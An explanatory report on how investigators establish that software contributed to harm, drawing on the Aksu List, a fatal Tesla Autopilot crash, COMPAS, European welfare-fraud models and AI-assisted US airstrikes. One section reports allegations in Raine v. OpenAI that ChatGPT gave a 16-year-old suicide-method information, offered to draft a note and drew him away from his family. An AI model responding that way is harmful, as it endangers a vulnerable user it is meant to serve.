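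One woman, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, appears on the list because the platform had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries". Her entry records four calls from a foreign number in March 2017 and their length in seconds. Researchers rang the number, and Ms. T's sister answered. She said police had interrogated Ms. T around the detention date on the list and had asked Ms. T specifically about her, because she lived abroad.

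Her account matters a great deal for the list's authenticity because it is a check on the flag itself, along with the date and the police's interest in it. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as close relatives, which is strong evidence that the list contains real people, but a forger with a genuine population register could have added invented flags to real names. The other checks are weaker. Two of nearly 200 identity numbers matched a public blacklist, but a forger could have copied them from it. A search of court verdicts for 20 people with listed crimes found nothing, though the verdict database is incomplete. The same source had also provided audio and video that Human Rights Watch concluded came from inside a detention facility in Aksu, which suggests that the source had access to such places.

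The list is evidence that officials used the system on named people, not only that the system contained a rule. It is weaker evidence of how much a flag mattered, because everyone on it was detained. If the platform flagged 2,500 people in the area and officials detained 2,000 of them, a flag usually led to detention. If it flagged 20,000, officials released or ignored nine out of ten, and the choice of whom to detain depended mostly on their own judgment. The list would be the same in both cases, so an investigator would also need the names of people whom the platform flagged but officials left alone.

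An official who had worked with the platform said that at first the police and village committee took away anyone whom an evaluator marked as suspicious. Later, he said, he and his colleagues had so many alerts to check that they asked leading questions, noted that everything was fine and rarely marked anyone. He also said that every locality had arrest quotas and that officials began to arrest people "randomly", including drunkards and people they considered lazy.

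As in Qabylqai's case, the quotas suggest that the platform affected who went to the camps more than how many did. Its effect varies from entry to entry. No neighbour would have known that Ms. T received four foreign calls, or how many seconds they lasted, so without some form of electronic surveillance, officials would probably have had no reason to pick her. Another entry records that a man studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and later let his wife wear a veil, which any older resident of his village could have told the police.

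### The crash in Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. By his account, the car was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which controls speed and steering while the driver is supposed to stay ready to take over. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

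Within moments of the crash, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot", a record of what its cameras had detected, to Tesla's servers. Tesla's system confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do. For years afterwards, Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the data. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that a Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy as well. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. That is hard to reconcile with the engineer's testimony unless the company had another copy.

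About two months after the crash, a police investigator took two computers from the wreck to a Tesla service centre. One, the Autopilot control unit, held the snapshot. A technician copied what he could onto a thumb drive and told the investigator that the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding contradictory evidence, and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data during the visit. Switching on the unit could have overwritten the data, as with a drone's memory.

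The lawyers got the computers back from the Florida Highway Patrol in 2024. They hired a self-described hacker, known online as greentheonly, who had spent years copying data from damaged Teslas. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it contained. He objected strongly, saying he would have advised the same thing if he had wanted to destroy evidence. After long negotiations, he worked from a forensic copy instead. That October, he found the snapshot data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it.

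The jury saw an annotated video he had made from the data, showing the last moments before the crash. The car detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. It kept planning a path straight through the parked SUV.

Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said the video proved that McGee had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. The detection distances alone don't support this. At 62 miles an hour a car covers about 91 feet a second, so if the Tesla kept that speed, it detected the SUV less than two seconds before the impact and the pedestrian about 1.3 seconds before. Smith's claim is stronger if he meant what a driver could see without the car's help, since signs and reflectors marked the end of the road.

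The same calculation limits what the victims' lawyers could show with the video. A car braking hard from that speed needs very roughly 160 feet to stop on a dry road. If it had braked the instant it detected the SUV, it might barely have stopped in time. If it had braked only when it detected the pedestrian, it would have crashed at a little over 30 miles an hour. A warning sound would have helped less than braking, because a driver looking for his phone needs about a second to look up and respond.

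### A third of the fault

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists awards of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

The 33% is a share of the blame, not a probability that Autopilot contributed. Jurors in an American civil case must find it more likely than not that a defect contributed before they divide responsibility. However sure they are that it contributed, the share they assign to it can be small or large.

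The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which argues for Tesla, lists three design defects that the victims' lawyers alleged. They said the car did not block Autopilot on roads like this one, had no camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and did not brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. The recovered data is mostly relevant to the braking. The other two defects would have mattered earlier, before the car detected anything, and their effect depends on what McGee would have done without them. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, he might have driven more carefully and left the phone on the floor, or he might have reached for it anyway.

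The Chamber, a business federation, argues that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car made in 2019 would have prevented the crash. If he did override them, the case that the system contributed to the crash is weaker, though he may have looked away only because he trusted the system. The comparison with other 2019 cars bears more on whether the car was legally defective than on causation. Florida law judges a product by the technology available when the company made it, so a missing camera can contribute to a death without counting as a defect.

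A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the fight over the data had probably had a significant impact on the verdict. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to pay the costs of recovering it. If the jurors were angry about the missing file, their verdict is a less reliable guide to how much the software contributed.

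In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. In her view, the evidence "more than supports" the finding that Autopilot contributed to the crash (Bolado, 2026, *Tesla Can't Escape $243M Autopilot Crash Verdict*). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending that summer, and no decision had been reported by early December.

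### Conversations that both sides have read

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, relying on his conversations with ChatGPT. He had started using the chatbot as a study aid in September 2024, according to *Raine v. OpenAI*, a summary of the complaint by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) recounts the parents' allegations that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and offered to help him draft a note. The parents also allege that it isolated him from people who loved him, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

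OpenAI relies on the same conversations. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, in its answer to the lawsuit, the company called the teenager's death a tragedy but said that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause it. OpenAI said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before using it.

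Both descriptions of the log could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still, in other messages, draw a teenager away from his family. The figure of 100 also means little without the total number of messages, the dates of the referrals and what the chatbot wrote next, especially whether it continued a dangerous conversation after the referral.

His earlier risk factors make it more likely that he would have died even without ChatGPT, but they don't rule out that it contributed. Under the NESS test, a long-standing vulnerability and a chatbot's replies can both be causes. He had lived with those risks for years and died about seven months after he began using the chatbot. This timing supports his parents' case only slightly, because a teenager who was getting worse for other reasons would probably also spend more time confiding in a chatbot.

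The log can't show what he would have done if the replies had been different. An engineer could replay the conversations on the same version of the model with stricter safeguards, repeating them many times because the replies vary from run to run. This would show whether OpenAI could have built a product that answered differently, which is relevant to a claim of defective design, but it wouldn't show how he would have responded.

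A chat log is better evidence of influence when it shows the user changing his plans after a reply. For example, a user might write that he plans to talk to his mother that evening, then agree to wait after the chatbot advises it. His mother can say whether he ever came to her. A harmful answer that he never mentioned again shows what the product did but reveals much less about its effect on him. Messages to friends, medical records and searches on other sites would help show what else was influencing him.

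Rulings in chatbot cases so far have mostly concerned whether and where the cases can go ahead. In an earlier lawsuit against Character.AI, another chatbot company, a judge let most of a family's claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. Judges generally assume at that stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling did not test causation. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let a lawsuit over a murder-suicide continue alongside a similar one in state court, which was also a procedural decision. None of these rulings decides whether a chatbot caused a death, and the Raine case was still under way in March 2026.

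People harmed by someone else's use of a chatbot start without access to the conversations. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, saying her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to plan threats against her. A San Francisco judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The family of someone killed in an air strike also starts without the relevant records, but usually has no court that can order their release.

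### Rules, events and words

| Record | What it shows | Link it supports best | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of the police app | The rules officers work under | Presence | Whether anyone applied a rule to a given person |
| Aksu List | Flags beside named detainees | Use | People flagged and left free |
| Car's collision snapshot | What the car detected, and in what order | Use, and part of contribution | What the driver would have done otherwise |
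| Chat history | The exact words on both sides | Use | How the words affected the user |

In the invented air strike, an investigator would want all these kinds of record. The targeting program's code might show that it raises a building's score when a militant's phone has been nearby. The log might show that a phone passed the family's house at 02:00, that the score rose a minute later, and that the officer opened the file at 09:04 and approved it at 09:05. A copy of her screen would show whether the program warned her that the map was four years old.

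The code alone shows only that a passing phone could have put the house on the list. If the investigator has just the log, she can see that the score rose after the phone passed, but the program may have raised it for another reason. The screen shows what the officer could have read in that minute. Together they would make a strong case that the program brought the house to the officer's attention, though she would still have to judge whether the officer would have approved it on other grounds.

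### Checking that the record is genuine

Hash values are less useful when they are computed years after the evidence was collected. The Autopilot unit was in police storage for most of the five years between the crash and the recovery, and it had been powered on at least once in that time. A hash computed in 2024 would reveal any later changes to the forensic copy, but it couldn't show what had happened to the chip since 2019.

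Recovered data can be checked against a second record held by someone else. Tesla's servers had received the snapshot within moments of the crash, so the company could compare its copy with the one from the chip. In court, Tesla did not call the recovered data false. Smith told the jury it was "an amazingly helpful piece of information". Chat histories can be checked the same way, because the company has its own copy and can object if a family's version leaves something out.

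Examiners can also check an extraction by repeating it. If two specialists use different tools to read the same memory chip without starting the computer, the hashes of their copies should match. A phone that is switched on keeps writing to its memory, so two full copies made an hour apart will differ even if nobody has tampered with it. Examiners then have to compare the individual files that matter. Human rights groups often collect phone data with AndroidQF and analyse it with MVT, two free tools whose code anyone can inspect. Amnesty International's *Strengthening the tools behind consensual forensics* (2026) describes an independent review that found the tools valuable but recommended stronger handling of evidence.

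The developer's digital signature is a further safeguard against forged software. Human Rights Watch matched the certificate in the Xinjiang app to the one in an app officially released by the same developer, a company then owned by a Chinese state military contractor. A forger would have needed the developer's private key to produce that match. Altering a signed Android app breaks the signature, so the version that Cure53 modified to open the screens could not have proved where the app came from.

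None of these checks shows that an analyst has read the code correctly, so someone else has to repeat the analysis. Human Rights Watch published its screenshots, which lets other Chinese speakers check the translations. Cure53 listed many of the files and commands it used, so another laboratory with the app could follow the same steps. Cure53 was itself a second reader, because Human Rights Watch had already reverse engineered the app and told Cure53 what it suspected. Cure53 did not confirm all of those suspicions, which suggests that it used its own judgment. But it relied on its client's description of the platform and talked to the client throughout, so its analysis was not a blind test.

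In the Tesla case, the person who found the data was anonymous and did not testify, so the court could not question him about his method. This mattered less because Tesla accepted the data. It may be impossible to repeat his work on a newer car, because he says Tesla has tightened access to its crash data and he could no longer extract it.

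## Statistical tests of automated decisions

A welfare office that scores every claimant for fraud makes thousands of similar decisions a year, so outsiders can look for patterns that no single file would show. They need either the system's outputs, ideally with what investigators later found about each person, or a working copy of the model that they can run on records they choose.

These tests usually produce findings about groups. Suppose a city's caseworkers used to flag 10% of single mothers for a fraud investigation, and the city flags 15% after it buys a scoring system. If nothing else changed, the system raised the rate. But a flagged mother can't tell from these rates whether she would have been flagged without the system.

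### COMPAS and the choice of measure

The best-known test of this kind concerned COMPAS, a commercial program that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica obtained two years of scores from a Florida sheriff's office through a public records request. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters matched the scores to later arrests by name and date of birth. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, the program had rated 45% of black people and 23% of white people as medium or high risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28% of black people and 48% of white people as low risk.

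Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, rejected ProPublica's measure of bias and relied on another, called predictive parity. A score meets it if defendants rated higher risk reoffend at the same rate in each group. COMPAS came close to this standard in ProPublica's own figures, where 63% of black defendants with a medium or high score reoffended, as did 59% of white defendants with such scores.

Both sides' figures were correct. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) and Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) then proved that a score generally can't be fair in both senses. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score can't be equally reliable for both groups and also make each kind of error at the same rate in both.

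For example, suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 500 people in the first and 250 in the second will reoffend. In each group, the score flags 60% of the future reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags will reoffend. In the first group it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40% of the 500 who would not reoffend. In the second it flags 250 people, 100 of them wrongly, which is 13% of the 750 who would not reoffend.

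Operators and critics of a system can often each find a fairness measure that supports their view, so an investigator should say which measure she used and why. When the harm is a false accusation, the natural choice is the false positive rate, the chance that the system flags someone who has done nothing wrong.

### Rotterdam: the model without the outcomes

Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit investigative newsroom based in the Netherlands, has tested several European welfare-fraud systems. In 2023 it and the magazine WIRED published an investigation of Rotterdam's system. From 2017 to 2021 Rotterdam used a model, first built with the consultancy Accenture, to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud. Each year the city investigated roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores. The model used 315 facts about each person, including age, Dutch language skills and caseworkers'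 remarks about appearance.

Reporters took nearly two years to get the model from Rotterdam. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how the city first released its source code and list of variables, and eventually the model file. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of the data instead. The web file that held the charts also contained the records themselves, without names. The city said this should not have happened and asked the reporters to delete the data.

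The reporters ran two tests on each variable. They first compared the scores of real groups, such as men and women. Then they changed the variable in copies of the dataset. For gender, for instance, they made everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other, and scored each record in both. Because the copies differ only in gender, any difference in a person's score comes from gender.

The two tests can produce very different results. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common among high scorers as in the data overall. When the reporters changed only parenthood, the factor for someone with one child fell to 1.09, so most of the gap came from other traits parents shared. For gender, the raw comparison understated the effect. Women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, but changing gender alone made a difference of almost 0.02, and the model was 1.25 times as likely to flag the female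 version of the data. Changing all the language variables from good Dutch to poor Dutch made a flag about 2.2 times as likely.

The reporters could show that the model scored women higher, but not whether women committed more or less fraud, because they never learned which people in the data had broken the rules. The data also differed from the city's real caseload. About half the people in it had broken a rule, compared with 21% of recipients the city checked at random, and it contained 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880. These differences make the exact ratios uncertain, though a second run on artificial data gave mostly similar results.

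Rotterdam largely agreed with the findings. It said its own tests had produced similar results and that it had changed the variables four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. It also agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. Operators rarely concede this much, and the concession is better evidence than a third run of the test would have been. The city declined to share details of the replacement model it was building.

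### Sweden: the outcomes without the model

Over three years, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency refused nearly every request from Lighthouse Reports about its fraud-scoring models. As an experiment, the reporters asked for figures that the agency had already published in its annual reports, and the agency said they were confidential. The reporters got their data from the agency's supervisory body, which had criticised one of the models in a 2018 report and released the numbers behind that report.

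The model scored parents who claimed a benefit for staying at home with a sick child. The data covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. For each person, the data recorded whether investigators found a mistake in the application. The random group makes the dataset especially useful because it shows how often each kind of parent makes mistakes, regardless of what the model predicted.

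Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet tested the data against six definitions of fairness and published the results in November 2024.

| Group and comparison | Chance of selection by the model | Chance of a flag for people who made no mistake | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 0.93 times |
| Foreign background, compared with Swedish | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
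| No degree, compared with a degree | 3.3 times | Over 3 times | 1.19 times |
| Income below the median, compared with above | 3.0 times | Over 3 times | 1.09 times |

For the last three groups, the agency could give the same answer as Northpointe, since a flag was correct more often for them than for the people they were compared with. It cannot give that answer for women, because flags were correct less often for them than for men. The model also selected women more often and wrongly flagged them more often, although women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men. The finding about women is therefore the strongest of the four, even though its ratios are the smallest.

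The agency did not dispute the analysis. It replied that wrongful selection is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. It also said that people entitled to a benefit would receive it whether or not the system flagged them, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The data covers flags and mistakes but not late or refused payments, so it can't be used to test that claim. It does establish that the agency used the model on these 5,082 people and that the investigations were unevenly distributed. Anyone trying to show that a family went without money because of a flag would also need the payment records.

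Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. Its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites the Lighthouse article. The agency using the model stopped that summer and told Computer Weekly that it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI law. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) then closed the case without ruling on whether the system had been lawful. The reporters still don't know which facts about a parent raised the score.

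### Amsterdam: tests run by the city

Amsterdam complied with a similar request at once. In early 2023 it was developing Smart Check, a model to decide which new welfare applications to investigate, and it gave reporters the code and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote their own tests and sent them to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, to the newsroom's knowledge. The city could have altered the totals. The reporters saw no sign that it had, but the city failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly.

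Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, none of which was gender or nationality. Even so, Lighthouse Reports found that among people whose applications did not merit investigation, the first version flagged 44% of non-Dutch applicants and 26% of Dutch ones. The share of flags that were wrong again showed the opposite pattern, at 40% for Dutch applicants and 33% for non-Dutch applicants.

The city chose to equalise a third measure, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. It changed how much weight past cases had in training, and the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared. When the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged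 more people than the city had intended. In November 2023 the official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot.

Chance may explain part of the reversal, because dividing 1,600 applications by group and type of error leaves few in each category. Even so, the reversal is a reason not to assume that a finding about bias in one version or year applies to another. For example, a Moroccan applicant whom the model flagged in July 2023 could not rely on the results from 2022.

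Amsterdam also measured the errors of the caseworkers whom the model was meant to replace, which few operators do. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city went back to using caseworkers after the pilot. Without a baseline like this, an investigator can show that a system is biased but not that it made anyone worse off than the people it replaced would have.

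### From a flag rate to one flagged person

With a baseline, an investigator can estimate how likely it is that a flagged person would have escaped without the system, which is the but-for test in the form of a probability. If p1 is the flag rate with the system and p0 the rate without it, the probability is at least

(p1 − p0) / p1

The city flags 15% of single mothers with the system (p1) and would have flagged 10% without it (p0). Out of 1,000 mothers, that is 150 with the system and 100 without it. Even if all 100 are among the 150, the other 50 were flagged only because of the system. So if nothing else is known about a flagged mother, the probability that she was flagged because of the system is at least 50 in 150, or one third.

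One third is a minimum because the system may also spare people whom the caseworkers would have flagged. The probability is exactly one third only if the system spares none of them. If the caseworkers would have flagged 100 entirely different mothers, none of the 150 would have been flagged without the system, and the probability is 100%. The two rates aren't enough to determine where the probability falls in that range.

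The formula also holds only if p0 applies to the same people in the same circumstances. If the city hired more investigators in the month it bought the system, a before-and-after comparison would attribute the effect of the extra staff to the software. Small samples make both rates uncertain. The result is an average for the group, so it may be badly wrong for a mother with an unusual file.

The formula gives more than one half only if the system more than doubles the flag rate. If p0 is 10% and p1 is 20%, the result is (20 − 10) / 20 = 1/2. American courts have often looked for a doubled risk in lawsuits over toxic chemicals because the balance of probabilities requires more than 50%. But the formula gives a minimum, so a smaller increase doesn't show that the system probably made no difference.

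The Swedish figures show how far the minimum can fall below the true probability. The model selected about 0.52% of some 978,000 applicants and picked women about 1.5 times as often as men, so it selected roughly 0.61% of women. A random draw of the same size would have selected 0.52% of women, so the formula gives a minimum probability of only about 15% that a woman selected by the model would otherwise have escaped selection. The true probability is over 99%, because a random draw would almost never have selected the same woman. The formula uses only the overall selection rates, which are similar, and doesn't account for the two methods picking different people.

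The formula requires a comparison of the same people with and without the system, so the ratios in the Swedish table can't be used in it. The ratio of 2.5 for foreign background would give 60%, but it compares two groups that may also differ in income, education and much else.

### Running one person's record again

An investigator with a copy of the model can run a stronger test by scoring one person's record, changing a single feature and scoring it again. If the score drops below the cutoff, that feature was necessary for the flag. Rotterdam's model always gives the same record the same score, so the test has a yes-or-no result.

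Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), a republished WIRED story, describes Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill woman of 61, typing her details into a reconstruction of Rotterdam's model. The model had selected her for investigation in 2021, and investigators took more than five months to close the case, having found no wrongdoing. The reconstruction started from an average person with a score of 0.3483. Her 20 years in the same house lowered the score, and changing the gender from male to female raised it from just over 0.4 to 0.5123. Her final score was 0.643, which counted as high risk.

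Her experiment shows that gender affected her score, but it doesn't show that gender put her on the list. The model combines 500 decision trees, in which the effect of one feature depends on the others, so each detail would have changed the score by a different amount if she had entered them in a different order. A cleaner test would change only the gender in her finished record, but the story doesn't report that score. She also may not have known the caseworkers' opinions recorded in some of the 315 fields, so the city's score for her could have been different.

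Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reports a similar exercise using places on the city's list of 30,000, where anyone above about 27,000 risked investigation. A typical 30-year-old man ranked 16,815. Changing him to a woman raised the rank by 4,542 places, adding two children by 2,134, the recent end of a long relationship by 3,267, and trouble paying bills by 1,959, which put the resulting single mother at 28,717. These effects don't simply add up in a model like this, so an investigator would have to run her final record four more times, changing one feature back each time. If they did add up, removing any one of the four would bring her back under 27,000, and each would pass the but-for test.

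Changing Ceelie's recorded gender to male in such a test shows how much that feature contributed. Estimating the system's contribution requires a comparison with what Rotterdam would have done without a model. The city investigated up to 6,000 of its 30,000 recipients a year by all methods combined. If it had chosen all 6,000 at random, she would have had a 20% chance of being investigated anyway, so there is about an 80% probability that the model made the difference. That estimate depends on the assumption of random selection. The city also ran checks on particular kinds of people, and one aimed at her district would have made an investigation much more likely.

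A high risk score doesn't prove that the city used it to select someone for investigation. Oran, whose real name WIRED withheld, fought a fraud accusation in court for three years and got back the €6,000 that Rotterdam had deducted from his benefits. He asked for his file, which showed that he was in the top 15% for risk but that the city had picked him in a check on single men, not through the algorithm.

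### Why these tests are rare in war

No outsider is publicly known to have run tests like these on a military targeting program. Armies keep the scores secret, so outsiders can't compare outputs or rerun the model. Under an arrangement like Amsterdam's, an army could in principle run an outsider's tests and return only totals, but the army would have to agree and the outsider would have to trust the totals.

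Outcomes are also much harder to establish in military targeting than in welfare cases. A welfare investigator can reopen an application and find nothing wrong with it, but outsiders often can't determine whether a dead man was a militant, and the army that killed him holds the intelligence on him. The closest thing to an outcome test is the 10% error rate that officers reported for Lavender. That figure covers only people the program marked and relies on the army's own judgment of who was a militant.

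Outsiders also lack a comparison group. Suppose the air force in the invented example bombs 10 of every 1,000 houses in a district the month before it adopts its program and 15 the month after. The formula gives one third, but the air force may also have loosened its rules or received more bombs in the second month. To estimate p0 fairly, outsiders would need a similar district where officers worked under the same orders without the program.

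Outsiders also lack a list of the houses that the program scored but the air force did not bomb. Even a complete record of the dead covers only the houses that were hit. Suppose a militant's phone had recently passed 40 of the 50 houses that the air force bombed. If such phones had also passed 80% of all the houses in the district, this pattern would not indicate that the program played a role. The Aksu List lacked a comparison group too, since it named only people whom officials had detained.

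## Official statements matched to casualty records

Outsiders can't test a secret targeting program, but they can compare what its operator has disclosed at different times. One official may announce that AI helped choose a night's targets, and another may admit months later that the same night's bombing killed a civilian. In March 2026, Airwars and the British newspaper The Independent matched two such disclosures by the US military. Their joint investigation, published by Airwars as *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), concerns Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who died in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border.

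### Eighty-five targets in one night

On 28 January 2024, a drone attack on a US base in Jordan killed three American service members. The US retaliated on the night of 2 February by bombing Iranian forces and allied militias in Iraq and Syria. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) reports that al-Rawi heard noise overhead and stepped out of his home, and that a US missile then destroyed a car next to him. His brother Anmar, a nurse, had to identify the remains.

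News reports disagree on whether 85 was the number of targets, air strikes or attacks. CENTCOM (2024), which runs US operations in the Middle East, announced that its aircraft had struck "more than 85 targets" with more than 125 munitions. *The US destroyed or damaged 84 of its 85 targets* (Liebermann and Bertrand, 2024) cites two defence officials who also counted targets. Bloomberg News reported 85 air strikes, and The Independent reported 85 attacks.

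The official figure of 85 is a count of targets, which were at seven facilities, three in Iraq and four in Syria. Under the US-led coalition's definition, dozens of weapons dropped on one compound can count as a single strike, so the 85 targets could amount to as few as seven strikes. Targets are the better unit here because one strike might hit both a building that software had found and one that analysts already knew about.

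### What the technology chief disclosed

Later that month Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, gave an interview about the bombing. Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* reports that machine-learning algorithms had "helped to narrow down targets for more than 85 US air strikes". The algorithms came from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017. Its computer-vision models look for objects such as rocket launchers in satellite images and other data. The Maven Smart System, a separate product that Palantir builds, displays their detections to analysts alongside other intelligence, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

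Moore said that Maven helped find possible targets but did not verify them or fire at them, and that a person checked every step involving AI. Her statement is strong evidence that CENTCOM used Maven in choosing that night's targets, but she did not mention al-Qaim.

### How Airwars records a death

The casualty records come from Airwars, whose researchers collect every public claim of civilian harm they can find, from local news, residents' groups, videos and Facebook pages that commemorate the dead. They sometimes include militant propaganda and label it as such. They then grade each incident using the criteria in Airwars' *Methodology*.

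| Grade | When Airwars uses it |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | A belligerent has accepted responsibility for the harm |
| Fair | Two or more credible sources report harm, and a belligerent was probably or certainly active nearby |
| Weak | Only one source reports the harm |
| Contested | Sources disagree about who was responsible or whether any civilian was harmed |
| Discounted | The dead were fighters, another party was probably responsible, or there was probably no civilian harm |

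Airwars separately grades the evidence of who carried out the strike. When recording the location, researchers list a school named in a post only as a nearby landmark unless an image proves that a bomb hit it.

For al-Qaim, Airwars lists 34 sources and estimates that one to three civilians died. Most sources, including people the researchers contacted directly, described al-Rawi as a civilian. But one Facebook post listed him and another man, Sattar al-Jughaifi, among a militia brigade's dead. Airwars therefore counted both men only in its maximum figure.

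Airwars now grades the incident "confirmed" because the US accepted responsibility. An incident can have that grade even if Airwars hasn't resolved every disagreement among its sources, and none of the grades covers how the attacker found the target.

### From two unnamed deaths to one name

The US-led task force in Iraq and Syria first acknowledged that night's civilian deaths on 31 December 2024. CJTF-OIR's *Quarterly Civilian Harm Report* (2024) attributes two deaths to US action near al-Qaim and the Syrian city of al-Mayadeen, without saying how many people died in each place. It cites Airwars as the source of the allegation and includes Airwars' code for each incident, so there is little doubt which records the task force had reviewed. Airwars had found local reports of one injured woman in al-Mayadeen but no named civilian dead, so al-Qaim was more likely to be where the two people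 died.

The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, released in July 2025, lists one adult man killed in al-Qaim and no civilian deaths from the bombing in Syria that night. It doesn't explain why the count fell from two deaths to one, and the renamed Department of War did not revise the entry in the following year's report.

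The entry doesn't name the man, who could have been either al-Rawi or al-Jughaifi. Airwars found al-Rawi's family online and obtained a letter dated 29 January 2025, in which a US Air Force general offered condolences for the loss of "Abdul Rahman Khaled Al-Rawi". The letter doesn't mention the circumstances of the strike or explicitly accept responsibility. But the Pentagon reported that the task force had contacted the dead man's family to express condolences, so the two documents together make it close to certain that he was al-Rawi.

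The match is partly circular, since the military reviewed the deaths because of Airwars' report, and Airwars then graded the incident "confirmed" because of the military's admission. The admission still corroborates that a US strike killed him. The reviewers had intelligence reports and a clear view of the strike from airborne sensors, and the military had no obvious reason to admit a death it could plausibly deny. The evidence that he was a civilian is a little weaker, because the unit interviewed no witnesses, did not visit the site, and may have read some of the same online posts as Airwars.

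The Pentagon applied a "more likely than not" standard of proof to the death and to US responsibility for it, but made no finding about software.

### From the night's targets to one target

If Maven had helped find 30 of the 85 targets and an investigator knew nothing else, the chance that it helped find the one in al-Qaim would be about 35%, which would not be enough for a civil court.

Bloomberg's paraphrase of Moore implies a much higher share. If the algorithms helped narrow down the targets for all of the strikes, they almost certainly played some part in this one. Moore's quoted words, "We’ve been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats", give no number. She may have meant that analysts ran the software on images of all seven facilities, or only that it had contributed to the list.

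An investigator can allow for both readings. Suppose she thinks it 60% likely that Moore meant every target, and 40% likely that the true number was 30. The chance that Maven supported the al-Qaim target is then

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.74

or 74%. That would be enough for a civil court, but it depends heavily on how she reads one sentence in a news story. A transcript of the interview would be more useful than further work on the arithmetic.

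Facts about the target could also change the estimate. Suppose 40 of the 85 targets were in Iraq, and Maven helped find 24 of those and six of the 45 in Syria. The total is still 30, but the chance that Maven helped find a given target in Iraq is 60%.

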